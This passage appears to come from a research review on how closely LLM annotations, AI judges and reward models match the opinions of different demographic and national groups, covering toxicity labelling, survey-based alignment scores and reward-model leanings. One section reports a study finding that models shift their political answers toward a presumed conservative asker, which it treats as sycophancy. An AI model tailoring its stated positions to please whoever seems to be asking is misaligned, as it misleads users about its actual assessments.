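Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B to label comments and emails from four datasets, with three differently worded prompts for each. They then compared the resulting 75,223 labels with those of individual annotators. The table shows which group the models agreed with more often, although not every difference was significant for every model.

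| Dataset and task | Race | Gender | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLPositionality, toxicity | Non-white | Not men | No college degree |
| POPQUORN comments, offensiveness | White | Not men (GPT-4o mini only) | No college degree |
| POPQUORN emails, politeness | White | Not men | College degree |
| Wikipedia comments, toxicity | Not recorded | Men | No clear difference |

The three models generally leaned the same way within a dataset, but the direction changed between datasets. Brown and colleagues infer that the leanings come mostly from the data, such as who the annotators were or what they judged, and not from a general bias in the models. The results would look the same, however, if the models shared a leaning that favours different groups on different tasks, for example because they had learned similar standards of toxicity and politeness.

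The leanings were also small. Brown and colleagues put the probability of agreeing with any one group between 0.46 and 0.55, and they conclude that under-representing particular groups "is not a substantial concern". Alipour and colleagues warn about the consequences of poorer agreement with Black annotators, but their estimate of 47% falls within this range. The two teams mainly disagree about whether a difference of a few points matters. A consistent three-point gap may be hard to see in a sample, but it could affect many people if a moderation system labels millions of comments.

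Two results from NLPositionality seem to contradict each other directly. Alipour and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's correlation was much higher with white annotators than with Black annotators, yet Brown and colleagues found that the models matched white annotators less often than non-white ones. The categories are probably part of the reason. Alipour and colleagues compare four ethnic groups, and white people make up 62% of the total. Brown and colleagues put everyone who isn't white into one category, and by their count only 28% of the annotators with a recorded race are white, so their non-white category must include many people outside the other study's four groups. NLPositionality recruited volunteers from more than 80 countries, so its non-white annotators are a very different population from those in an American dataset. A good match with Asian annotators alone, with whom GPT-4o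 mini had a correlation of 0.65, could hide a poor match with Black annotators.

### Why difficulty predicts agreement so well

In Brown and colleagues' regressions, the strongest predictor of a match by far was label entropy, which measures how evenly people's labels are spread over the options and is zero when everyone chooses the same label. Comparisons between two texts show the same effect. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and any two of them agreed only 56% of the time. An AI judge matched the majority on 72% of the pairs of arguments, and it did better on pairs where more people agreed.

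This is partly arithmetic, since a model can match nine out of ten people when nine of them agree, but only five when they are evenly split. Entropy therefore mainly predicts how many people a model can match, rather than which people.

A model can also agree with one group on every disputed text, as the imaginary judges J and K did, and still show only a small difference in overall agreement. If two groups disagree on ten comments in 100, the gap is only ten points. To find out which group a model agrees with more, a researcher would have to look at the disputed comments alone, which also have the highest entropy. The strength of entropy as a predictor therefore doesn't show that models agree equally with both groups.

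Demographic traits explain little of the variation among people, which limits how large a group difference can be. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed tweets, each of which six people had labelled as sexist or not. They fitted a mixed model, a regression with a separate term for each tweet and each annotator, so that a group doesn't look more sensitive just because it saw more blatant tweets. Gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together accounted for about 8% of the variance in the labels, and the content of the tweets was the dominant factor. Researchers could use the same kind of model to study AI judges, with a match between the judge and the annotator as the outcome.

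### Differences that depend on the text

An overall agreement rate can also hide differences that cancel out. *Who and What?* (2026) describes earlier work in which more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other people did, but rated texts in African American English as more toxic. A judge could agree with conservatives on both kinds of text, while a judge that tends to flag comments in general would agree with them only on the texts in African American English. If the dataset has a similar number of each kind, the second judge might seem to have no political leaning.

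*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* shows that such interactions are common among people. Using 135,556 labels from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the researchers compared annotators with and without a given trait, separately for each kind of target. They found a significant difference in 900 of the 1,950 combinations of trait and target. Teenagers and young adults generally saw less hate than other annotators did, while middle-aged and older people generally saw more.

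Most of the differences were mild. Among pairs of labels that differed, the researchers took the share in which the group's label was more hateful and subtracted the share in which it was less hateful. The result was 0.74 for men rating comments about gay people, so the man's label was more hateful in 87% of the disagreements. For most combinations, the result was between -0.35 and 0.35, so the group's label was more hateful in roughly one third to two thirds of the disagreements.

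The researchers then had Solar relabel the comments while playing each annotator, with the same recorded traits. Its labels barely changed with the person it was playing, and only 65 of the 1,950 combinations showed a significant difference. In the 36 combinations where people also differed significantly, the model's differences were practically uncorrelated with theirs (−0.105). Because Solar was role-playing, these results don't show whom it resembles without such a prompt.

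Alipour and colleagues studied only gender and ethnicity, and Brown and colleagues added education. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also looked at age and found that people's ratings of offensiveness and politeness differed most between age groups. A model's labels might therefore resemble those of one age group more clearly than those of one gender or race, but neither of the larger comparisons could detect this because neither included age.

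How closely AI labels match an annotator's may also depend on where the annotator is from. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with one to eight billion parameters on four content moderation datasets, and found that all four models consistently diverged from annotators from Sub-Saharan Africa. They summarised each annotator by the quartiles of a score for how far the person's labels departed from the model's predictions. They summarised the model in the same way, using only texts where its label matched nobody's, and compared the two summaries. But the quartiles don't show which texts caused the mismatch, so two people who disagree with each other on every text could have the same summary. The finding is a reason to include region in larger studies, preferably with stronger models and a more direct measure of agreement.

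### Crowdworkers and experts

Subgroups can also be defined by expertise. Developers decide whether to hire crowdworkers or screened experts, and the two can judge the same answers differently. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compares more than 100 crowdworkers with trust and safety experts on 350 chatbot conversations, and finds that their disagreements depend on the content and structure of the dialogue. To avoid the tie-breaking problem described earlier, Jha looked only at the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers still chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them.

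Jha then had three open-weight models judge a sample of 2,500 comparisons in both orders and kept those on which a judge gave consistent answers. The possible verdicts were A, B and a tie, so chance agreement would be well below 50%.

| AI judge | Agreement with expert majority | Agreement with crowd majority | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 (3.4 to 10.3) |
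| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 (2.2 to 8.2) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 (0.8 to 6.7) |

All three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts. The two experts often disagreed, which left the verdict to a tie-breaking rule and could have made expert majorities harder to match. But the crowdworkers also split on 45% of the comparisons where the experts agreed, so the rule probably affected both groups to a similar degree. Repeating the analysis on the 2,885 unanimous comparisons would be a cleaner test because none of them needed the rule.

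The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Jha's first attempt to replicate the result with the smaller Qwen model, on half as many comparisons, gave a difference of 3.2 points with an interval that included zero. The difference became significant only after he increased the sample. His planned main analysis, which used all the comparisons and not just the consistent ones, gave three differences of 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the intervals reached zero. Jha reports all of this himself, but the paper is a single-author preprint, so an independent replication would be valuable.

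Jha also withdrew his first explanation, that noise in the judges' labels was hiding part of the effect. If that were right, more consistent judges should lean further toward the crowd. Instead, the judge that most often changed its answer when he swapped the order leaned furthest, and the most consistent judge leaned least. He now suggests that developers may have trained these models on crowdworkers' preference labels, but he couldn't test this because he has no information about their training data.

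The order of the answers, described earlier, and the output format both changed the verdicts more than the choice of annotators did. The output format had the larger effect. When Jha changed it from a structured record to a single token, one judge gave the same verdict on only 47.2% of 500 comparisons. The changes favoured B, with 146 verdicts moving from A to B and three from B to A. The relationship a researcher finds between a judge and a group might therefore depend on the output format.

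The difference between experts and crowdworkers can also disappear from summary results. When Jha ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref by how often they won, expert and crowd labels produced the same ranking. He estimates that with 20 chatbots spread over the same range, switching from one group's labels to the other's would almost certainly change the order of at least two. Reward models learn from individual labels, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that the two groups' labels are interchangeable for training.

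### Which differences recur

The best-supported demographic result is that AI labels agree less with Black annotators than with white annotators. This gap appeared in five datasets with three models and remained after adjustment for difficulty. It is about three points when measured on individual labels. AI labels agree more with women than with men in most of the datasets, but this difference reverses in others and depends on the measure. Differences by education have no consistent direction. AI labels also agree more with crowdworkers, by about as much as the racial gap, but this result comes from a single dataset.

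Format and order can have large effects on a model's labels even when the model agrees slightly more with some groups than others. If a new prompt changes half of the labels but affects agreement with every group equally, the difference between groups stays the same. Brown and colleagues found that prompt wording affected agreement less than entropy or the choice of model did, and their three models mostly kept the same leanings within each dataset. Still, anyone who reports a three-point difference from a single prompt should check that it also appears with a second one.

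Nearly all of this evidence concerns offensiveness, toxicity, politeness or safety, because researchers in those fields had reason to record who the annotators were. They expected judgments of insults to vary with annotators' identity and experience, and worried that a majority vote would discard the views of the people being insulted. Developers of preference datasets usually wanted a single best answer, so they had less reason to keep such details.

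The results may not carry over to preferences between answers. Group differences that come only from how severely people rate would disappear, because rating both answers more severely doesn't change which one a person prefers. The traits that matter may also change. A person's race is plausibly relevant to whether they find a joke about race offensive, but less obviously relevant to whether they find a 356-word answer about gold and silver necklaces too long.

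## Opinion surveys put to language models and reward models

Opinion surveys cover far more topics than ratings of offensive language. Pollsters ask thousands of people about guns, religion, work and technology, and record each person's age, income, education and politics. Researchers have asked language models the same questions to find out which groups give the most similar answers. But a model that answers survey questions as liberals do may still rate texts differently from them, because judging a text is a different task.

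### From a survey question to an alignment score

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set out a method that many later studies adapted. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, a group of US adults whom the Pew Research Center surveys regularly. The researchers prompted a language model with each question and its options, labelled A, B, C and so on, and recorded the probability it gave each letter as its next output. They left out the option to refuse and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which gave the model's opinion distribution. A group's opinion distribution is the share of its members who chose each answer.

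They compare two distributions by the 1-Wasserstein distance, W, which is the least amount of shifting that turns one into the other. Shifting the whole distribution by one option costs 1, and shifting a tenth of it by one option costs 0.1. With N ordered answers the largest possible distance is N − 1, so for each question

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

The overall score is the average over questions. It is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they are concentrated at opposite ends of the scale on every question.

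Suppose a survey asks how much people worry about climate change, and the options are a great deal, a fair amount, not much and not at all. In group P, the shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, while a model gives the options 60%, 30%, 10% and 0%. To turn P's answers into the model's, 20 points must move from the second option to the first, 20 from the third to the second, and 10 from the fourth to the third. W is therefore 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the alignment is 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83. In group Q, the shares are 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%. Only 10 points must move, from the first option to the second, so W is 0.1 and the alignment is 0.97.

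The next table adds a model that spreads its probability evenly and one that puts all of it on the first option.

| Model's opinion distribution | Alignment with P (40, 30, 20, 10) | Alignment with Q (70, 20, 10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Worried (60, 30, 10, 0) | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Even (25, 25, 25, 25) | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Single answer (100, 0, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The worried model and the even model match P equally well, although the first gives more worried answers than P and the second has no leaning. The even model looks closer to P than to Q only because P's members are more divided than Q's.

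Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because it takes the order of the answers into account. If everyone in a group answered "a great deal", a measure that ignored order would give the same score to a model that always answered "a fair amount" and one that always answered "not at all". When the last option is a hedge such as "neither", they place it in the middle of the scale.

### Human feedback and the resemblance to American groups

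Santurkar and colleagues compared the survey answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 US groups. Models trained only on internet text were closest to moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's models tuned with human feedback were closest to people who were liberal, wealthy and well educated. The table gives some scores for davinci, which was not tuned this way, and text-davinci-003, which was.

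| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model is further from every group, including liberals, who became the closest group because their score fell least. Their being closest therefore doesn't show that human feedback made the model a good match for them. Even the least typical of the 60 groups was closer to the US public as a whole than any of the nine models was.

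All scores fell partly because text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, higher than any large group of Americans gives him. When the researchers sharpened each group's distribution to put nearly all the weight on its most common answer, text-davinci-003 matched the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. It gave the typical liberal answer but didn't reflect the disagreement among liberals.

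The groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young and had degrees. This suggests that the contractors' views passed into the models, but OpenAI has not published who labelled the data for its production systems. Human feedback doesn't always have this effect, since AI21's tuned model stayed close to the groups that untuned models matched. Almost none of the contractors were over 65, but this can't fully explain why the tuned models matched people over 65 poorly, because the untuned models did too.

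The closest group also changes with the topic. Even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion. Santurkar and colleagues found that a model's closest group overall was also its closest group on a given topic only some of the time, with averages ranging from 39% to 62% of topics. The religion questions are therefore a better guide than the overall score to whose views a judge might bring to conversations about religion.

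### Placing models among countries

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. The researchers measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's and a country's answer distributions. This distance ignores the order of the options. The one model they tested, from Anthropic, answered most like people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

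They also varied the amount of human feedback training and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. This doesn't fit easily with the shift in OpenAI's models, but differences between the two companies' labellers may explain it. Most of Anthropic's labellers were North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census.

The model's answers were again more concentrated than people's. On whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it assigned a 1.35% probability to the economy, which 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose. Translating the questions into Russian still left its answers closer to Americans' than to Russians'. Asking how someone from Russia would answer moved its answers toward Russian opinion overall, but sometimes through a stereotype. With that prompt, it assigned a 74% probability to the answer that sex between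 unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, although only about 31% of Russians say so, the same share as in the United States.

Neither dataset gives models and people positions on a common map. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used one that political scientists already had, the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. It summarises each country's average answers to ten survey questions as a point on two axes:

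- The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include environmental protection and tolerance of foreigners, gender equality and different sexual orientations.
- The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which go with more acceptance of divorce, abortion and euthanasia.

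The ten questions ask about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, homosexuality, abortion, priorities for the country, and priorities for raising children. The axes come from a principal component analysis of the human answers alone, so the map is anchored in the sense described earlier.

The updated study covers five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024 and 107 countries and territories. All five models were on the self-expression side, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and its average distance from a country was 2.42. The models varied more on the vertical axis. GPT-3 was near the world average, while GPT-3.5-turbo, the first of the five trained with human feedback, was much more secular. Tao and colleagues suggest that the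 feedback may have caused the shift, but GPT-4 was also trained with it and was near the average.

The prompts told each model, in these or similar words, that it was an average human being. A model that followed this instruction literally should have given answers near the middle of the world's population rather than close to Finland's. Either the models had a skewed picture of the average person or the instruction had little effect, and we can't tell which from the results. Naming a country in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's average distance to 1.57. Its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so naming a country can worsen a match that was already close.

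A model 0.20 units from Finland's average may still be far from most individual Finns. The axes also describe differences between countries, so the map may not represent what two neighbours in Helsinki disagree about.

### Repetitions with newer models

Recent models still lean left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports this lean in all six models tested, on two political questionnaires and on Pew's panel questions. On the 62-item Political Compass Test, scored here from −2 (left) to +2 (right), the averages ranged from −1.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to −0.42 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored between −1.10 and −1.18, so the lean barely changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) also places every model it covers on the economic left and the socially libertarian side of the same test.

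In the 2026 study, the models' answers also depended on who seemed to be asking. When the prompt presented the asker as a conservative Republican, their answers to Pew's questions moved to the right, and the models furthest to the left moved most (a correlation of 0.80). The study cites this as evidence that the models accommodate their audience and have no fixed ideology. Six models are few for such a claim, and a model further to the left also has more room to move right. If the effect is real, it could matter for AI judges, because the request in a comparison often gives clues about its writer. A judge might then take different political positions in different conversations.

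*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the work on the cultural map with 12 models, rebuilding the map from the 88 countries with complete data. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including three Qwen models developed in China, were all on the self-expression side. Some of their positions are listed below.

| Model | Survival to self-expression | Traditional to secular-rational |
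|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 |

GPT-4o is close to where Tao and colleagues found OpenAI's models on average, at (3.35, 0.50). The models are all on the same side of the map, but they are far from one another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini are 5.2 units apart, more than the 4.1 units between GPT-4o and Jordan on the earlier map. Most of the 12 models are small or from 2024, so the study gives limited information about the models that developers now use as judges.

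Tao and colleagues had suggested that the skew might come from English prompts, the training text or the developers' own values. The Qwen results count against the simplest training-text explanation, that models trained on a lot of Chinese text will answer like Chinese people. But Nguyen and Ahmad asked all their questions in English, so they couldn't test whether the models would answer differently in Chinese.

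### Objections to surveying models, and replies

The order and labels of the options can affect a model's answers more than their content does. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly census survey, to 43 models. Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, while most answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. But each untuned model spread its answers about equally widely on both questions. The models also had a substantial bias toward the option labelled A. GPT-2 could seem to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population, depending on the order of the options for sex.

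To remove these effects, the researchers averaged each model's answers over the possible orders. The untuned models then gave every option nearly the same probability, whatever the question. The tuned models' answers varied more but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 matched people best, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

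This is a problem for the alignment score, because a model that spreads its answers evenly will seem closest to whichever group is most divided, as with group P above. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data, OpinionQA and the international surveys. In Pew's polls, the most evenly divided groups by income, ideology and religion are people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that Santurkar and colleagues had found closest to untuned models. People over 65 and widowed people are the least evenly divided groups by age and marital status, which would explain why they scored low even with models that had never learned from a labeller.

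An even split may be a sensible answer to the census survey, which asks for facts about the respondent, because a language model has no sex or health insurance. This doesn't explain why the same pattern appears in opinion surveys. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in different orders and reported the same results. That addresses the effect of option order, but it doesn't rule out a preference for divided groups.

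The newer models provide a better reply, because their answers are often far from even. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked how justifiable homosexuality is, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models always gave the highest of ten ratings. Even answers would also average around zero on a balanced political test, not −1.1. Even answers may therefore explain much of what early work found in untuned models, but they can't explain the left lean of current ones.

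Critics also object to forcing a model to choose. Santurkar and colleagues found refusal rates as low as 1–2% among tuned models in the multiple-choice format, but their method considers only the option letters, and the most probable letter may not match what the model would have written. When Nguyen and Ahmad let models write their answers, Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts. AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, always refused the question on national pride. These questions account for much of the separation between countries on the map, so leaving them out would change what the map measures.

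This objection is weaker when the model serves as a judge. A chatbot can decline to take sides, but a judge comparing two answers usually has to pick one, and a developer will train on its choice. A forced choice could also reveal a leaning that doesn't show in conversation.

Answers also change with the wording of the prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad measured this for each model and question with a noise-to-signal ratio:

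ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the same prompt runs ten times, σ_prompt is the standard deviation over 30 versions of the prompt, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. For example, if these are 0.5, 1 and 1.2 on a ten-point question, the ratio is (0.5 + 1) / 1.2 = 1.25. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, and for 6 of GPT-4o's 10 questions. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different rating for homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, though the standard deviation of its ratings was only 1.23 points.

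These figures are good reasons not to say that a model is closer to Finland than to Sweden, but weaker reasons to doubt that it is closer to Finland than to Jordan. The ratio divides by the spread between models, not between countries, so it would be high for models that all gave nearly the same answer, even if that answer was far from what people in most countries say. The ratio also describes a single answer, while Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings, which cancels some of the noise. The general direction of the results has stayed the same across many changes of wording and model, but a model's precise position or single nearest country would probably change.

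Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can make it less reliable. AceGPT sometimes refused the original question about how important God is, so Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" instead. The question was the least reliable of the ten with their wording and the fifth least reliable with the original wording.

### Surveying reward models

A reward model never has to write an answer, so it can't refuse one. Its scores are also closer to the training signal than a chatbot's survey answers are. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, surveyed seven open reward models by presenting each question with its options, adding one option as the answer, and recording the score. A softmax function turns the scores for all the options into an opinion distribution:

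share of option i = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + … + e^(r_N))

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Elle compared the results with those of people in OpinionQA, using Wasserstein distance, and in PRISM, using Jensen-Shannon distance. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for a model called Beaver to 0.930 for the larger of two Pythia models. Scores depended more on the reward model than on the human group, but the models ranked the groups in much the same order. On OpinionQA, the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and people with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

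The order was most consistent for income groups, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, followed by political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80). It was less consistent for levels of education (0.42) and ethnic groups (0.30), so the claim about less educated people is less secure than the one about people with low incomes.

These groups are nearly the opposite of the liberal, wealthy and educated people whom OpenAI's tuned models resembled. Part of the explanation may be the softmax step, which depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Take the climate question again, with two reward models that rank the four options identically but use different scales:

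| Scores for the four options | Opinion distribution after softmax | Alignment with P | Alignment with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 | 33%, 27%, 22%, 18% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 2, 1, 0, −1 | 64%, 24%, 9%, 3% | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Multiplying every score by five changes the closest group from P to Q, although the ranking of the options stays the same. The size of a gap between scores is meaningful in the Bradley-Terry model, but not every reward model's scores are calibrated this way. A developer can also in effect rescale the scores by changing how strongly the reward counts in training. Even a well-calibrated gap describes which answer labellers would prefer from a chatbot, not how many people hold each opinion.

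Reward models with small gaps between their scores have nearly even distributions, so they would seem closest to the most divided groups. Low-income people are one such group in Pew's polls, and they also ranked high in Elle's study. This may explain much of the ranking, though it is an inference from the work of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who did not test reward models. A simple check would be to rank the groups by their alignment with an even distribution and see whether the reward models' ranking differs. Another would be to ignore the size of the gaps and count how often a reward model scores a group's more popular option higher.

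The models' age could also matter. All seven date from around 2023, and Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. Developers have since built reward models on much stronger language models, which may read survey questions better. Elle expects better models to improve the absolute scores but is more concerned about the shared ranking of groups.

Elle also tested whether a prompt could steer the reward models toward groups defined by 12 traits. The prompt either described a person from the group, told the model to answer as a member, or included a survey question about the trait with the group's answer. Most models matched a group better without the prompt, and the effect sizes were small, at 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064 for the three methods. In a separate test on sentences about gender, profession, race and religion, steering made two of the models more likely to reward a stereotype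 and one less likely. The failure isn't very surprising, since developers train reward models to score answers to ordinary requests, and that training need not teach them to change their standards for a different kind of person.

### Where reward models get their leanings

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, studied reward models with a method that doesn't depend on matching a group's distribution. They found a left-leaning bias in existing open reward models, and a stronger one in larger models. The reward models they trained on datasets meant to teach truthfulness also tended to lean left. A reward model can lean left and still closely match low-income Southerners. It might score left-leaning answers slightly higher on average, while the gaps between its scores on most survey questions are small enough to make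 it look like a divided group.

A reward model's lean may also come from the language model it was built on, not only from the labellers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma language models and the others on Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work on this question, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same preference labels.

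The difference held across 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively higher, while Gemma-based models did the same for words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. When the researchers applied a dictionary of moral terms, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

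Christian and colleagues then traced the difference to the language models themselves. Gemma and Llama already gave these words different probabilities before preference training. In all 21 pairings of a Llama and a Gemma model, the probability of "Freedom" relative to "Love" was higher under Llama. When the researchers trained new reward models on identical data, the difference persisted.

A reward model's resemblance to people can come from both the labels and the text that the underlying language model learned from. A developer who recruited a perfectly representative group of labellers could still find that a reward model built on Gemma leans differently from one built on Llama. The study doesn't compare the models with groups of people, so it can't show which group would agree more with the "Freedom" model. Researchers could ask people the same one-word questions in a survey and compare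 the answers with the models' scores.

### Whether survey answers predict judgements

Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether alignment on multiple-choice questions carries over to other uses of a model. Tao and colleagues caution that although people's answers to value surveys correlate with some of their behaviour, researchers can't assume the same is true of language models.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes research in which language models tended to rate left-leaning news outlets as more credible, authoritative and objective than right-leaning ones. This fits the survey results but isn't a strong test of them, because the ratings could reflect differences in the outlets' accuracy, and rating a newspaper by reputation is easier than comparing two unsigned answers.

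A more direct test would use AI judges that differ in their survey answers. Each would compare pairs of answers to the same political question, one written from the left and one from the right, with length and accuracy held equal. If survey answers predict judgements, the judges furthest to the left on the survey should choose the left-leaning answers most often. Judges with varied positions may be hard to find, because nearly all current models lean the same way. Llama 4 Maverick, which scored −0.42, would be one of the more useful models to include. The survey and the comparisons would also need to use the same description of the asker, because a hint about the asker's politics can shift a model's answers.

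A reward model answers a survey question by scoring each option as if a chatbot had written it, so its survey answers are already judgements of text. But an option such as "a fair amount" is much shorter than a full answer of several paragraphs, where tone, length and formatting also affect the score.

Zhang and colleagues found few political disagreements in preference datasets, so even perfect predictions on political pairs would cover only a small part of what AI judges do. A Pew survey about abortion and national pride gives no information about whether a judge prefers the longer of two answers about necklaces.

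## Whether AI feedback narrows the range of views

Some people who tell a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain how training data can miss what many people want. A religious reply can disappear at three points. The models that write the candidate answers may never produce one, so no rater can choose it. The raters may nearly always prefer the secular reply. Training may turn a mild preference for secular replies into a chatbot that writes almost nothing else. AI feedback changes who does the rating, so it directly affects the second point. A chatbot trained on human ratings could be just as narrow because of the other two.

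### The answers that raters can choose from

Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared what people want from chatbots with what chatbots write. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "Who were the Normans?" Each person saw 20 of them and, for each one, chose among four answers written by Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default answer. The researchers picked the other three from answers the model wrote when told to vary the values it expressed. Two of these stood at opposite ends of a value dimension, and the third was balanced. For 70% of the requests, the dimension was one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map.

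A secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer 0. A person's position on each axis was their average score, excluding default answers. In all five countries, positions clustered around the balanced answer but spread widely on both sides of it.

The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests in their own words, 20 times each. GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced one that people had seen and coded the answer on the same scale. It made each comparison in both orders, and when the two verdicts conflicted, the researchers kept the one it gave the higher probability. On answers that people had labelled, GPT-4o was right 80–84% of the time on the traditional versus secular-rational axis and 88–91% on the survival versus self-expression axis. In English, nearly all the models fell on the secular-rational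 and self-expression sides of these axes.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preference scores. They took the lowest score of any model on each axis and counted the people who scored at or above both. If the lowest scores were 0.55 on the first axis and 0.6 on the second, a person at (0.7, 0.65) would count as covered, but a person at (0.7, 0.5) would not. A person at (1, 1) would also count, even if no model were near them. The other 59% of people made choices that were, on at least one axis, more traditional or more survival-oriented than the answers of every model.

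The 41% also includes a good deal of noise, because each person made few choices. Of the 20 requests, about 14 would concern the two axes, or seven per axis if they divide evenly. Someone who picked at random among the three curated answers seven times on each axis would score at least 0.5 on both axes about 35% of the time. So if the lowest model scores were close to 0.5, people choosing at random would produce a figure not far below 41%. The survey shows that people don't all choose the secular-rational answer, but this figure alone can't show how many consistently want something else.

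The evidence about the models is firmer. When a model wrote four answers to a request, at least one was traditional 15% of the time, on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Four independent answers would reach about the same 15% if each had a 4% chance of being traditional. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, didn't reliably add answers with different values. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B emphasised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi.

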